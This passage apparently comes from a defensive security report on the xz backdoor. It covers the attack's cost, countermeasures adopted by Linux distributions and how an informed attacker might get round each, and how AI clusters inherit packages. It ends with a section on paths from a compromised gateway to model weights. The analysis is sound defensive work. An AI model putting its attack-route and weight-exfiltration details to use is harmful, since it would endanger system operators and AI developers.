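The table gives a rough estimate of the labour, based on the commits, emails and code. It assumes an 1,800-hour working year and starts from Jia Tan's first patch to xz, 29 months (126 weeks) before the disclosure.

| Work | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Being Jia Tan in public | 10 hours a week: 0.7 person-years | 25 hours a week: 1.75 person-years |
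| Building and testing the backdoor | One person for 4 months: 0.3 | Two people for 9 months: 1.5 |
| Other personas, planning and supervision | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.2 person-years | About 4.3 person-years |

The high figure for public work is based on Bachmeyer's five busy hours a day, five days a week. The time needed for the backdoor is the least certain, because outsiders don't know how much the attackers reused from earlier projects. At $200,000 per person-year, including overheads, the total is between about $240,000 and $850,000.

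That is very little for a large intelligence service. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the US National Security Agency was spending $25.1 million that year to buy software vulnerabilities. The xz operation would have cost 1% to 3% of that, so the same budget would have paid for about 30 such operations even at the high estimate, though finding enough skilled people might have been harder than finding the money.

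The price therefore does not suggest that a state was responsible. Many criminal groups could have afforded it. The meat company JBS paid one such group a ransom of $11 million in 2021. One person could also have done the 1.2 person-years of work in evenings and weekends. But the low price makes it less plausible that a state with this ability would try only once, and AI tools have since made such work cheaper.

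### Was xz the only one?

On 15 April 2024, two organisations that support open-source software, the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), published a joint warning. OpenJS looks after many widely used JavaScript projects. Its council had received a series of similar emails under different names, asking it to update one of these projects to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities. The senders wanted OpenJS to make them maintainers, though they had done little work on the project. OpenJS gave none of them access. It had noticed a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted their leaders and CISA.

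These cases clearly resemble those of Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, but nobody in them seems to have contributed good work for months before asking for anything, which is what made Jia Tan so effective. Some people want to maintain a famous project because it looks good on a CV, and they may send pushy emails too. The foundations' warning included no malicious code and named no attacker. It is good evidence that people try to persuade projects to give them control, but much weaker evidence of another long, patient operation like Jia Tan's.

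F-Droid, an app store for free Android software, had a closer parallel in 2020, which its developer Hans-Christoph Steiner described after the xz backdoor became public. A new contributor submitted an improvement to the search feature that users had often requested, and other unfamiliar accounts pressed the team to accept it. The code would have let an attacker interfere with the app's database. Reviewers noticed the flaw, and the contributor then tried to delete the submission. Steiner thought the flaw was deliberate but admitted it might have been an embarrassing mistake.

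As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed later case of a persona spending a year or more earning a maintainer's trust and then attacking the project. Reports of "supply chain attacks" are common, but most involve a different method. In September 2025, for example, attackers used a phishing email to take over the account of a developer who maintained several very popular JavaScript packages. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes attackers who changed the configuration of AOMEI Technology's update servers for short periods to deliver a trojan. Other attackers upload new malicious packages. The security entrepreneur Feross Aboukhadijeh said in 2024 that his company had detected more than 20,000 of them.

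These account hijackings are much easier to count than patient takeovers, because the account's owner usually notices soon and raises the alarm. Stronger login security can also prevent the theft. Neither safeguard applied to Jia Tan, who owned the account and had permission to use it. Even a long list of hijackings is therefore almost no help in estimating how many people like Jia Tan there are.

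Schneier thinks that similar operations have probably succeeded before, because the discovery of the xz backdoor was so lucky. Bachmeyer saw no reason to think that the people behind it had attacked other packages, because their work on liblzma looked custom-made to him, from the fast checksum code to the route into sshd. Both could be right, since other groups could have run other operations. Boehs (2024), in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, calls Jia Tan's earlier change to libarchive "deeply suspicious", but that change could not have done much damage.

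People found the xz backdoor because it was slow and caused errors in a testing tool, and a better one might have had neither problem. That luck supports Schneier's argument, but one case cannot show how strongly. Nobody knows what share of such operations observers expose. If they expose half, one discovery suggests about two in total; if they expose a tenth, it suggests about ten.

After the disclosure, contributors to the Openwall list searched other projects for code and signing keys like Jia Tan's, apparently without finding a second backdoor. Nealon (2025) examined whether records of contributions could reveal malicious personas. A search for copies of Jia Tan's methods can find the same group reusing them, or a careless imitator. It will probably miss a group that hides its code differently, and it cannot detect an attacker who is still making useful, honest contributions and has not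 yet added malicious code.

Even a thorough search could miss other operations like this one. Suppose that five had succeeded and that the searches had a 20% chance of exposing each one. The chance of finding none of them would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 20 operations, it would be about 1%. On those assumptions, finding nothing would be good evidence against dozens of hidden backdoors but poor evidence against a handful. If the chance of exposing each one were only 5%, the chance of missing all 20 would be more than a third.

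Outsiders may see little of an attempt to plant flawed code, as an experiment on the Linux kernel shows. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent kernel developers a few flawed patches under invented names to test whether reviewers would catch the flaws. The reviewers did not realise that the senders were fictitious, and most kernel developers learned of the experiment from the researchers' paper.

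## 2024 to 2026: what Linux distributions changed, and whether it would have stopped xz

Distributions cannot reliably recognise a patient impostor like Jia Tan, so most of their changes since March 2024 close off parts of the route by which the malicious code reached sshd. Within weeks of the discovery, Lins and colleagues made the first systematic study of such measures. They traced the attack from the first patches to the running server and considered which known safeguards might have interrupted it, but they called the analysis preliminary and did not grade the measures. Analysts have since reverse-engineered the whole backdoor, so firmer judgements are possible about whether each measure would have stopped the original attack and whether it would stop a future attacker who has studied it.

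### Fewer libraries inside sshd

Developers cut the link between sshd and liblzma in two places. Systemd 256, released in June 2024, included the change already under way before the discovery, so libsystemd now loads a compression library only when a program needs one. OpenSSH 9.8, released on 1 July 2024, made libsystemd unnecessary for sshd by adding a small piece of code to notify systemd when sshd is ready. The code sends a short message, READY=1, to an address that systemd supplies. Debian had already changed its OpenSSH patch in a similar way that April.

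During the first discussions of the backdoor, a contributor to the Fedora mailing list asked why libsystemd needed three compression libraries when network services used it for something so simple. In newer distributions, programs that load libsystemd no longer automatically load those libraries too. Ubuntu 24.04 still uses systemd 255, however, so any program there that loads libsystemd also loads liblzma.

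Either change would have stopped the 2024 attack by keeping liblzma out of sshd's memory at startup. OpenSSH 9.8 would also have defeated that particular backdoor, because it moved connection handling, including key checks, into a separate program called sshd-session, and the backdoor worked only in a program started as /usr/sbin/sshd. This protection was accidental, since OpenSSH's developers made the split for other reasons, and an attacker could get around it by changing one file name.

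An attacker who knew about these changes would choose a different library. OpenSSH still uses zlib, another small compression library, and most distributions add libraries for login modules and access control. The attacker could also keep liblzma and target a program that needs it, such as dpkg, which runs as root whenever an administrator installs a package. Corbet wrote in the first week that without the route through systemd, the attackers would have found another. Removing a library from sshd still reduces the number of projects whose maintainers an attacker could cultivate to reach it.

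Lins and colleagues suggest taking the same idea further by running code such as decompression in a separate process with very few rights. Android does this with its media decoders, and browsers do it with web pages. Lins and colleagues expect the loss of speed to be tolerable. The main obstacle is labour, because each project has to design its own separation, and they knew of no general tool for doing so.

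### Tarballs and repositories

The attackers put the script that triggered the backdoor only in the release tarball. Many people therefore proposed that distributions build from the public repository, or at least compare the tarball with it.

Few packages worked that way in 2024. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server programs depend on. Only 10 used the archive that a hosting site generates automatically from the repository. They could not trace the exact origin of nine, and the rest used hand-made archives or some separate channel. Some mature projects have no public repository. The maintainer of Postfix, a mail server, had said he would never want to share his code before releasing it.

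Debian's own xz package apparently still starts from the hand-made tarball. In October 2026 Otto Kekäläinen, one of its packagers, traced a failing test to pre-generated build files that were shipped with the source but are not in the repository. A month earlier he had removed an old command for making the source archive from Git, because packagers could now import new versions with the standard tool that most Debian packages use. Both changes are in the commit messages on Debian's tracker page for XZ Utils.

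Building from the repository would have stopped the attack in the form it took. The two test files would still have been there, but nothing would have unpacked them. Comparing the tarball with the repository would probably have exposed the attack too, but the reviewer would have had to recreate all the generated files in the tarball and notice that one did not match. One contributor to the Debian mailing list (2024) already made such comparisons when packaging software and was surprised to learn that many other packagers had no tools for this.

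It is much less clear what would have happened if the attackers had expected the comparison. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a discussion on Debian's mailing list, Vincent Bernat argued that they would have put the trigger in the repository as well. Another developer replied that more people now compile and test code from repositories than from tarballs, so someone might have noticed it there. A contributor to another Debian mailing list thread (2024) pointed out that the attackers had already hidden the backdoor itself in the repository without anyone noticing.

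Marc Deslauriers sided with Bernat in a comment on LWN. He doubted that anyone would have noticed the script in the repository, and thought it had been easy to find because the tarball differed from the repository. A reader replied that the attackers could have chosen either place and had evidently considered the tarball safer. The reader's argument is stronger, because Collin read the commits and could have asked why Jia Tan was adding a file that the standard tools create anyway. But having more people compile from the repository would not have helped much, because the script acted only during the build of a Debian or Red Hat package.

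Kekäläinen considered the same problem in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a later guide to auditing packages published on Optimized by Otto. When he discussed it on the podcast Open Source Security (2025), the summary called the attack nearly impossible to detect.

### Reproducible builds, signatures and provenance

By December 2026, Debian's tracker page for XZ Utils showed that independent rebuilds of version 5.8.5 had matched the published files on four types of processor. Version 5.6.0 would have passed the same test, because anyone who rebuilt Debian's package from the same tarball with the same tools would have run the same malicious script and got the same backdoored library. Reproducible builds were more useful after the backdoor was discovered, when they helped Debian check that its build machines were clean.

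Malka (2025) argues in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that reproducible builds could have revealed the attack. The method is to compile the library once from the tarball and once from the repository, then compare the results. A tarball that hasn't been tampered with should produce the same files as the repository, even if its build scripts look different, so nobody has to read hundreds of lines of generated code. For xz, the comparison would have worked only inside a Debian or Red Hat package build. It would also have failed if the attackers had put the trigger in the repository, because both libraries would then have contained the backdoor.

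Signatures were even less likely to stop the attack, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases and did so with a genuine key. Cox notes that the signatures later let people tell Collin's archives from the attacker's, which saved a lot of work in the clean-up. Lins and colleagues recommend adding a transparency log, a public record of every release, so that maintainers can notice releases they did not make. That would help against a stolen key, but not in the xz case, because Collin knew about the February 2024 release and had no reason to object.

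A provenance record goes further by identifying the source code, instructions and machine used to produce a file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* describes these records and newer signing systems as partial mitigations. An accurate record for version 5.6.0 would have shown that Jia Tan made the tarball on a private computer, which was normal for projects like xz. The record would have helped only if distributions had refused tarballs made that way.

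Lins and colleagues propose something similar. A hosting site's automatic build service would make the release archives from instructions in the repository, and the site would mark anything a developer uploaded by hand as less trustworthy. The attackers would then have had to put every part of the attack in the repository. Like building from the repository, this makes the code easier to inspect but does not ensure that anyone inspects it.

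### A second reviewer, and test files that nobody can read

Lins and colleagues list approval by a second person among the standard precautions. For xz, that person would have been Collin. He would have seen two new sample files for a decompression test, submitted by a colleague of two years who often wrote tests, and nobody could have read the files' contents. The altered build script would not have come up for approval because it was never in the repository.

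Jia Tan did need an outsider's approval for one step. When Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz to stop testing the ifunc code, an automatic check found that the request came from a listed contact for xz and labelled it ready to merge. Google's staff quickly approved it, and one of their security engineers later explained that developers can choose which parts of their projects OSS-Fuzz tests. The rule was reasonable, but it meant that the approval depended almost entirely on the trust Collin had already given Jia Tan.

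A rule about test files would have been more effective. Lins and colleagues would prefer projects to store the commands that create a test file and run them when testing begins. This would have made it harder for Jia Tan to hide the backdoor in a test file. A short, readable program can generate any amount of random-looking data from a fixed starting value, but it can't generate the backdoor's 88 kilobytes of machine code unless it contains that code.

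Collin has moved in this direction, although the hand-made samples have no program that generates them. The notes for version 5.6.2, reproduced in NewReleases' *github tukaani-project/xz v5.6.2*, include instructions for recreating the test files for ARM64 processors. He also removed two tests from 2009 because their sample files were hard for others to reproduce. According to his notes on the Tukaani website, he kept the test entry for RISC-V in case someone supplied proper files and the program that made them.

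Readers of Corbet's article suggested a simpler measure, which was to deny the build access to the test data. If Debian's build machines had deleted the test folder before compiling xz, the script would have found nothing to unpack. An attacker who expected this could hide the data in a picture or the documentation, though a compression library has fewer places to hide 88 kilobytes than a desktop program with hundreds of icons.

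### Waiting before an update

The best-known new defence against malicious releases is to delay adopting new versions. In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff looked at ten prominent supply-chain attacks, including xz, and found that defenders usually noticed them within a week of the first damage. He recommended that projects wait seven days before adopting a new version of any dependency, a "cooldown" that he estimated would reduce exposure by 80–90%. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports that package tools for several programming languages have added cooldowns or are considering them.

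A seven-day cooldown would have been far too short to stop the xz backdoor, since version 5.6.0 was public for 34 days before Freund's warning. A user following that rule could have installed it on 2 March and had the backdoor for almost four weeks. Debian testing and openSUSE Tumbleweed received the version ten and twelve days after its release, so the rule would not have delayed either. Debian still normally requires only five days in unstable before a package moves to testing.

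Delaying the update for 35 days would have worked, but only because other people did not wait. Freund found the backdoor on a machine that ran Debian unstable. If everyone had waited 35 days, the search would hardly have begun when the delay ended. Woodruff answers that security companies scan new packages immediately and have a financial reason to find malware first. That is a good answer for the crude attacks that make up most of his list, but no company's scanner found the xz backdoor, which was encrypted and looked like test data.

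Cal Paterson, another developer, thinks cooldowns are unfair to people who update early. He proposes that the package index hold each new release in a public queue before distributing it, and cites Debian's stable release as a successful example. The queue would also alert a project's maintainers to a release they had not made. That alert, like a transparency log, would not have helped with xz.

Long waits also delay fixes. Collin announced a security fix in xz 5.8.4 on 9 September 2026. A strict 35-day rule would have held it back until 14 October. That bug appears only after a program has run out of memory, so the delay would have done little harm, but five weeks without a fix for a serious flaw in sshd would be dangerous. Brockmeier's readers pointed out that if maintainers can mark a release as urgent to skip the wait, a malicious maintainer can do the same.

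An attacker who knows the waiting period can also program the backdoor to stay inactive until it has passed. If the xz backdoor had been set to activate two months after the release, it would not have caused the slow logins that Freund noticed in March, though the Valgrind errors might still have revealed it.

### The measures compared

Lins and colleagues also suggest that new maintainers could prove their identity electronically, as the European Union's eIDAS system allows, but warn that attackers can steal an identity or pay someone to lend one. They note that anyone with enough resources can earn influence by contributing, and contrast this with the Tor anonymity network, where a small group of people the community knows personally must agree on important decisions. They also ask whether courts could punish an attack like this one even if nobody used the backdoor, though investigators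 would first have to find the attacker.

The second column of this table summarises their position. The last two are judgements based on how the backdoor worked.

| Measure | View of Lins and colleagues | Effect on the 2024 attack | Effect on an attacker who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping liblzma out of sshd | They propose isolating library code in general | Would have stopped it | Forces a search for another library or program |
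| Building from the repository | Recommended | Would have stopped it | Forces the trigger into public view, where people may still miss it |
| Comparing tarball and repository | Tarballs should be reproducible | Would probably have exposed it | Same as above |
| Reproducible builds from the tarball | No help if the source is bad | None | None |
| Signatures and transparency logs | Useful against stolen keys | None, except in the clean-up | None if the attacker is a maintainer |
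| Automatic builds of release archives | Recommended | Would have stopped it if distributions had insisted | Forces the trigger into the repository |
| Approval by a second person | A standard precaution | Probably none | Requires a second persona or a trusting colleague |
| Test files made from readable code | Preferable to stored binary files | Would probably have stopped it | Forces the attacker to hide the data elsewhere |
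| Seven-day wait | Not considered | None in the end | None |
| Wait of more than 34 days | Not considered | Would have protected those who waited | Little if the backdoor starts late |
| Proof of identity | Helpful, but open to theft and bribery | Unknown; depends on who was behind it | Small for an intelligence service |
| Paid maintainers | More time for review, and harder to bribe | Uncertain | Makes the attack slower and dearer |
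| Prosecution | A possible deterrent | None so far | Small for a foreign state |

The measures that would have worked each remove a place where the attackers could hide code, so a later attacker has to find another. That makes them worth having, but the work falls on different people. OpenSSH's developers removed a dependency once, for everyone, while comparing archives or questioning test files takes someone's time at every release, in thousands of projects. Lins and colleagues expected other routes to remain even if everyone adopted all their suggestions, especially in old build systems that few people understand.

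### Trust and money

Corbet predicted in April 2024 that the attack would make maintainers more reluctant to trust helpful strangers, and thought this both sad and counterproductive. A few months later, Tidelift, which pays maintainers to look after their software, surveyed more than 400 of them. Grams's *In the wake of the xz utils hack, two-thirds of maintainers* reports that 88% knew about the attack. Of those, 66% agreed that they had become less trusting of contributions from outsiders or felt the need to check them more carefully. Only 37% said the same about their co-maintainers, and 27% said the attack had added to their stress.

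These figures probably overstate the loss of trust, because the question combined distrust with greater care, and a maintainer can check code more carefully without suspecting its author. Judging by the first two figures, the attack seems to have made people more careful about newcomers' patches, which in this case were harmless, than about colleagues who can publish a release, even though Jia Tan was a co-maintainer when he added the backdoor. Distrust can also discourage contributors. One respondent wanted to add another layer of checks but wrote, "I cannot afford to be pushing people away."

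More money could make this easier, and OpenSSL, which protects much of the traffic on the web, is a precedent. When researchers found Heartbleed, a serious bug in OpenSSL, in 2014, the project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Cox cites an estimate that an audit costing about $100,000 would have caught the mistake. Within two months of the discovery, the Linux Foundation had raised $5.4 million, according to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2* (2026), and OpenSSL got paid developers and an audit.

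Nothing similar seems to have happened to xz. The analysis that Linux Stans describes found no new funding for it after the backdoor, but it counted only money from Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency, the industry-backed Alpha-Omega project, and the donation sites Open Collective and GitHub Sponsors. Collin opened an account with another donation service, Liberapay, in January 2025 (Larhzu), so the count would not include any money he receives there.

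In October 2026 the Dutch foundation NLnet (2026) announced grants for 47 open-source projects in one round, including a C compiler meant to help people build software from a small trusted base. But applicants must propose something to build, and a tired maintainer whose library mostly needs someone to answer bug reports may have neither a plan nor the time to write one.

Publicity can help maintainers who ask for funding. Sudo lets a user run commands as root, so a backdoor in it would be very valuable to an attacker. Todd Miller, who has maintained sudo since the early 1990s, wrote in February 2026 that he was looking for a sponsor. After The Register reported on his search, the project's budget on Open Collective rose to about $61,700 a year, according to sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet*.

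### How many projects depend on one or two people

That sheets.works analysis is also the source of a widely repeated figure. Its author chose 23 projects whose code is built into everyday devices and websites, and used their commit records to work out how many people had made at least ten changes to each one between 7 October 2025 and 7 October 2026, leaving out merges and automatic changes. In 11 of the 23, only one or two people had made that many. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, then ran a headline claiming that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) apparently reports the same count.

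Eleven of 23 is nearly half, but the author chose the 23 projects, and a sample of famous examples cannot support a claim about critical software in general. The count also measures who writes code, not who may publish it. A finished library may need only a few changes a year, and the count would leave out someone who reviews every change but writes none.

The measure would have been misleading for xz in 2023. Jia Tan, the attacker, made 304 changes that year and Collin made 172, so xz would have looked healthier than in 2021 because it had two busy contributors. In 2025, with Jia Tan gone, Collin wrote 97% of the changes, so the measure again ranks xz among the most fragile projects in the list.

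Larger studies support the general picture. Census III, a survey of widely used open-source software by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, drew on more than 12 million observations. In 64% of the most-used projects, four or fewer developers had written 80% of the commits, reports Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026). On npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, about half of the roughly 13,000 packages with more than a million downloads in a month had a single maintainer, according to the programme Open Source Security (2025). These counts use different definitions, so they can't be combined into one percentage, but they all suggest that xz was fairly ordinary in relying on so few people.

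Having a larger team does not always prevent burnout. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern. Poor AI-written contributions were also taking up their attention at the time.

### XZ Utils since the attack

GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's and closed the xz repositories while people were still trying to analyse them. It restored his account on 2 April 2024 and the repositories a week later. Collin moved the project's web page back to his own site and stopped the project's email address from forwarding to Jia Tan.

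Some people wanted him to rewrite the repository's history to remove the eight malicious commits, mainly because antivirus programs would otherwise flag the files. He left the history as it was because the files are harmless without the trigger (Larhzu). This also lets anyone study them.

The clean version 5.6.2 no longer used ifunc, the feature through which the backdoor started, though an attacker who can add compiled code to a library could presumably add an ifunc resolver too. Collin also planned to leave ready-made programming documentation out of future tarballs, partly so that they would contain fewer generated files. He had become firmer about disclosure as well, writing on the Tukaani website that for anything like a backdoor, "fast full disclosure is the only correct way".

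Since then Collin has continued to publish releases, and more people have been looking at the code. Debian's *Information on source package xz-utils* lists four vulnerabilities reported after the backdoor, all now resolved. Collin announced one of them in March (*XZ Utils 5.8.3 and a security fix*, 2026). It predated version 5.0.0, so it had been in every stable release, but he thought no real program was likely to trigger it. Another was the memory error he fixed in September (*XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix*, 2026).

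Some of the extra scrutiny comes from companies that use the library. According to the project's commit log, kept by Collin (2026), he corrected several small mistakes in February that reviewers had found in a proposed change to .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. One was a misspelled name that might have prevented xz from compiling on some systems. The log also shows that he has started to include licence information that helps other tools produce a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Other people contribute occasional patches, but Collin still does most of the work.

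At least two people now actively maintain Debian's xz package, arguably more than maintain xz itself. They uploaded version 5.8.5 on 3 December 2026. Two days later, it had not yet entered Debian's testing distribution because some automatic tests had failed and the five-day waiting period had not ended. Debian had also just listed three new security issues in the older versions.

Collin has also promised an article about how the backdoor got into the releases and what others can learn from it. He has written that it is taking much longer than he expected and that he does not want to estimate when it will be ready.

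## 2025 and 2026: what AI clusters inherit from their base images and who checks it

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train and run large AI models, also sells complete AI servers, called DGX, with an operating system called DGX OS already installed. NVIDIA's *DGX OS 7 / Ubuntu 24.04* describes version 7 as a customised Ubuntu 24.04 with extra drivers, settings and diagnostic tools. That Ubuntu release would probably have contained the backdoor if Freund had found it a month later. DGX OS 7 runs on servers from the A100 generation onwards and on the newer GB200 and GB300 racks, which link 72 chips into one system. Canonical (2025) recommended the same Ubuntu release to customers who install the software on those racks themselves.

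NVIDIA moved DGX OS to Ubuntu 26.04 with version 8, released on 31 August 2026. But NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) list support for the GB200 and GB300 as coming in a future release, so DGX OS on those racks was still based on Ubuntu 24.04. Not every AI cluster runs Ubuntu. NVIDIA also supports Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Rocky Linux, a free equivalent, and the largest AI companies may use customised systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

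The containers on these hosts often include another copy of Ubuntu. NVIDIA's *CUDA DL Release 26.02* describes a general deep learning container that uses Ubuntu 24.04. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* explains that the company's container for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, inherits libraries from the general one. NVIDIA's *PyG Release 26.02* describes a third container, built on the PyTorch one, for neural networks that work on graphs. A researcher who uses the graph container therefore relies on system packages that somebody else chose three layers down.

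Customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can rent a machine that starts from a system image with PyTorch already installed. AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.12 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260718* (2026) shows that the July 2026 version of the image used Ubuntu 24.04.4 and included sshd. An older AWS container for training with PyTorch 2.7 uses Ubuntu 22.04.

### One image, package by package

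The PyTorch project publishes its own images, separate from NVIDIA's, in a collection with about 15 million downloads. Ecosyste.ms, a public index of software, gives the contents of one of them in its entry *pytorch/pytorch : 2.9.0-cuda13.0-cudnn9-runtime*. The entry gives a total of 126 dependencies but lists only 118, all of them Ubuntu 22.04 packages.

The image's builders asked for very few of these packages. Debian's source archive has a copy of the build file for the next minor version, 2.9.1. The last stage of that build, which produces the finished image, installs three Ubuntu packages by name. One contains the certificates that programs need for secure connections, and the other two help developers work with JPEG and PNG pictures. If the builders did the same for 2.9.0, they chose about 2.5% of the packages on the list.

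Judging by Ubuntu's usual dependencies, about 14 more were installed because those three needed them. The remaining hundred were already in the Ubuntu base image. One of them is liblzma 5.2.5, which predates Jia Tan's involvement. The image has no sshd.

The builders were not careless. They told the package manager to leave out optional extras, and it would make little sense for PyTorch's developers to decide which compression library Ubuntu should use, since distributions exist to make such decisions for others. Still, the low number shows how much the builders rely on the distribution.

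The list of Ubuntu packages also leaves out software installed by Conda, a separate package system popular with Python users. The build file copies a whole Conda directory into the image, including Conda's own Python and compiled libraries.

NVIDIA's images can be larger. NVIDIA's *Package Index* lists 174 Ubuntu packages in a container for running trained AI models, including a C compiler and sshd. sshd may be there because the container also has a Python package for spreading a job over several machines, and such jobs often start their workers through SSH. The container's copy of liblzma is the clean version that Ubuntu labelled 5.6.1+really5.4.5 after the attack.

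### Do these libraries arrive without review?

Several organizations check the software that AI clusters inherit from their base images. Developers at Debian and Ubuntu test and sign packages, and they accept only small, explained changes to a stable release. Companies that build on these packages add their own checks. AWS says it scans all the software in its PyTorch containers for vulnerabilities and patches it. NVIDIA sells supported versions of its PyTorch container and, in *PyTorch October 2024 (PB 24h2)* (2024), promised nine months of monthly patches for high and critical vulnerabilities. For the operating system, NVIDIA's *Release Guidance* refers DGX owners to Ubuntu's security notices, which list known flaws in Ubuntu's packages. NVIDIA also advises owners to upgrade a few machines first and check that their applications still work.

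Nearly all of these checks look for known flaws or for changes that break something. Once a distribution ships a new version of a small library, hardly anyone checks it for deliberate sabotage. The distribution's own packagers would probably miss it too, as Fedora's did in 2024.

One reason is the number of changes. The July 2026 AWS image had new versions of 65 packages, including sshd. Others were for showing a start-up screen, reading Windows disks and decoding photographs, which most training jobs don't need. To read every change in that update, an operator would have to understand dozens of unrelated projects.

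The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect model weights and set out what an AI company itself should check. It interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most important operations of the most capable states. At the first level, a company reviews whether software is reputable before using it, a check that xz would have passed easily before March 2024. At the third, the company keeps an inventory of its software. The fourth requires trustworthy build records for all software, which would not have helped much with xz because the maintainer was the attacker. The fifth level is the only one at which RAND recommends using software that the company has written itself or obtained from "an extremely reliable source", and very few organisations could replace Ubuntu on those terms.

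### Why scanners and component lists miss a new backdoor

A typical vulnerability scanner reads the image's package database and looks up each package's name and version in a catalogue of published flaws. It does not examine what the programs do. The xz backdoor had no entry until 29 March 2024, when it became CVE-2024-3094. If a company had scanned a backdoored Debian system on 28 March, the scanner would have reported no problem with liblzma, but two days later, with an updated catalogue, it would have reported a critical flaw in the same file.

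Scanning for known flaws is still useful, because attackers break into far more systems through old, published flaws than through secret backdoors. But a clean scan means only that nobody has reported a problem with the package versions it checked. Scanning more often does not reveal a hidden backdoor until someone discovers it, as Freund did with xz. Scanners can also miss a library that is not in the system's package database, such as one installed with Conda, though better scanners read several package systems.

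A software bill of materials (SBOM) has the same limitation. An accurate one for an infected machine would have listed liblzma 5.6.0, which was correct and looked ordinary. An SBOM helps after the discovery, when an operator with ten thousand machines has to find the infected ones the same day. How much it helps depends on its level of detail. NVIDIA's bill of materials for the software that manages GB200 racks lists Ubuntu 24.04.1 and DGX OS 7.1 as components. Those two entries do not show which version of liblzma is installed, so an operator would also need the package lists from the machines.

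Some tools look for suspicious techniques instead of names. Within a day of Freund's warning, the security company Binarly released a free scanner that searches compiled files for tampering with ifunc resolvers, the functions through which the xz backdoor started. It can recognise the backdoor even if the file has been renamed or has a false version number. However, its developers already knew how the xz backdoor started, and the scanner could miss malicious code that starts in another way.

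### The images that kept the backdoor

Binarly later tested its tools for this kind of detection on nearly 15 terabytes of container images, which it had originally collected to look for leaked passwords and keys. Its *Persistent Risk*, published on 12 August 2025, reports that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, the main public site for container images, still contained the backdoor more than a year after its discovery. Ten had labels dated 11 March 2024, and two had lost their labels.

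Binarly then searched for images that other people had built on those 12. Docker Hub doesn't list the images based on a given one, and its nearly 12 million repositories are too many to search completely. Binarly therefore compiled a list of likely repositories by hand, added some that Google returned for the fingerprints of the infected files, and wrote a program to check every image in them. It found two dozen more infected images. It did not look for images built on those, and it left out Fedora and openSUSE because Docker Hub keeps old Debian images but not old images of those two distributions.

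Binarly reports more than 35 images. Its tables have 36 entries, but two are different labels for the same image, so there are 35 distinct images. This is a minimum, and it can't be converted to a percentage because the researchers chose repositories where they expected to find something. The count also provides little evidence about AI systems in particular. The closest cases are eight images with OpenCV, a computer vision library.

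Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images. They declined, saying that exploitation in a container was very unlikely and that people should use current images. Binarly partly agrees, since exploitation would require sshd to be running in the container and reachable over the network by someone who holds the attackers' private key.

The Debian images do not include sshd, which also supports the maintainers' view of the danger. Anyone who adds sshd today will normally get a version from Debian's current archive, and Debian's sshd has not loaded liblzma through libsystemd since April 2024. The risky combination of sshd and the backdoored liblzma would mostly exist in containers built with sshd in March 2024 and never rebuilt.

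Their advice to use current images is less convincing. Four of the infected images Binarly listed, including two OpenCV images and a collection of security tools, were the latest available under their labels. A user who took the newest version, as the maintainers recommend, would still have received the backdoor. Old images can have historical value, as Collin's decision to keep the malicious commits in the xz repository suggests, but Debian could have moved them somewhere nobody would use them as a base by accident.

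### From a library to a cluster

Another backdoor like the one in xz would first have to load into a program that runs as root and accepts connections. The xz backdoor reached sshd through libsystemd. DGX OS 7 is based on Ubuntu 24.04, where OpenSSH no longer depends on that library, and Ubuntu's *Noble Numbat Release Notes* give the backdoor as the reason for the change. But sshd still loads other libraries, and clusters run other services as root to schedule jobs, start containers and monitor the machines.

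The libraries that deserve attention resemble liblzma in three ways. They are small, old and finished enough that one or two people can maintain them in their spare time. They process complicated data, so generated scripts and unreadable test files seem normal. Other software brings them into privileged programs, so the people who run those programs have no particular reason to think about them.

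For the reasons given at the start, the host matters more than the container, but this is less clear in AI clusters than elsewhere. Some AI containers include sshd, as NVIDIA's package list shows, and operators often give containers direct access to the AI chips and shared storage. A backdoor in such a container could reach the weights its job uses without taking over the host.

The attackers would also need a network path to the server. The xz backdoor made no outbound connections and relied on the attackers connecting to sshd. This helped it avoid attention, but made it useless on machines they could not reach. Operators normally give compute servers private addresses that are unreachable from the internet, and administrators log in through a gateway.

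That arrangement would protect the compute servers only if the gateway were safe. A gateway is often a Linux server running sshd, and it may well use the same distribution as the rest of the cluster. If it faced the internet and had the infected library, the attackers could take it over with one command, then use the same private key on the servers behind it. The backdoor could suppress sshd's log messages, but not network equipment's records of connections between machines. Putting the gateway behind a separate login system that runs different software would block the attack at the first step, unless the attackers had another way in.

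A backdoor could instead connect to the attackers from inside the cluster, without needing an incoming connection. But many operators also restrict outgoing connections, and a compression library that opened one would be easier to notice than one that waited for an incoming connection.

### What root on one machine gives

Root on a server that is running a model usually gives access to at least some of its weights. The attacker can read the files the job loaded them from or, with more effort, copy them from memory. How much of the model a server holds in memory depends on the hardware. NVIDIA lists the DGX B300 with 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, so a single machine could hold a 2-terabyte model. A GB300 rack contains 18 servers, each with its own operating system. If the same model is spread evenly across the rack, each server has about 110 gigabytes of it in memory.

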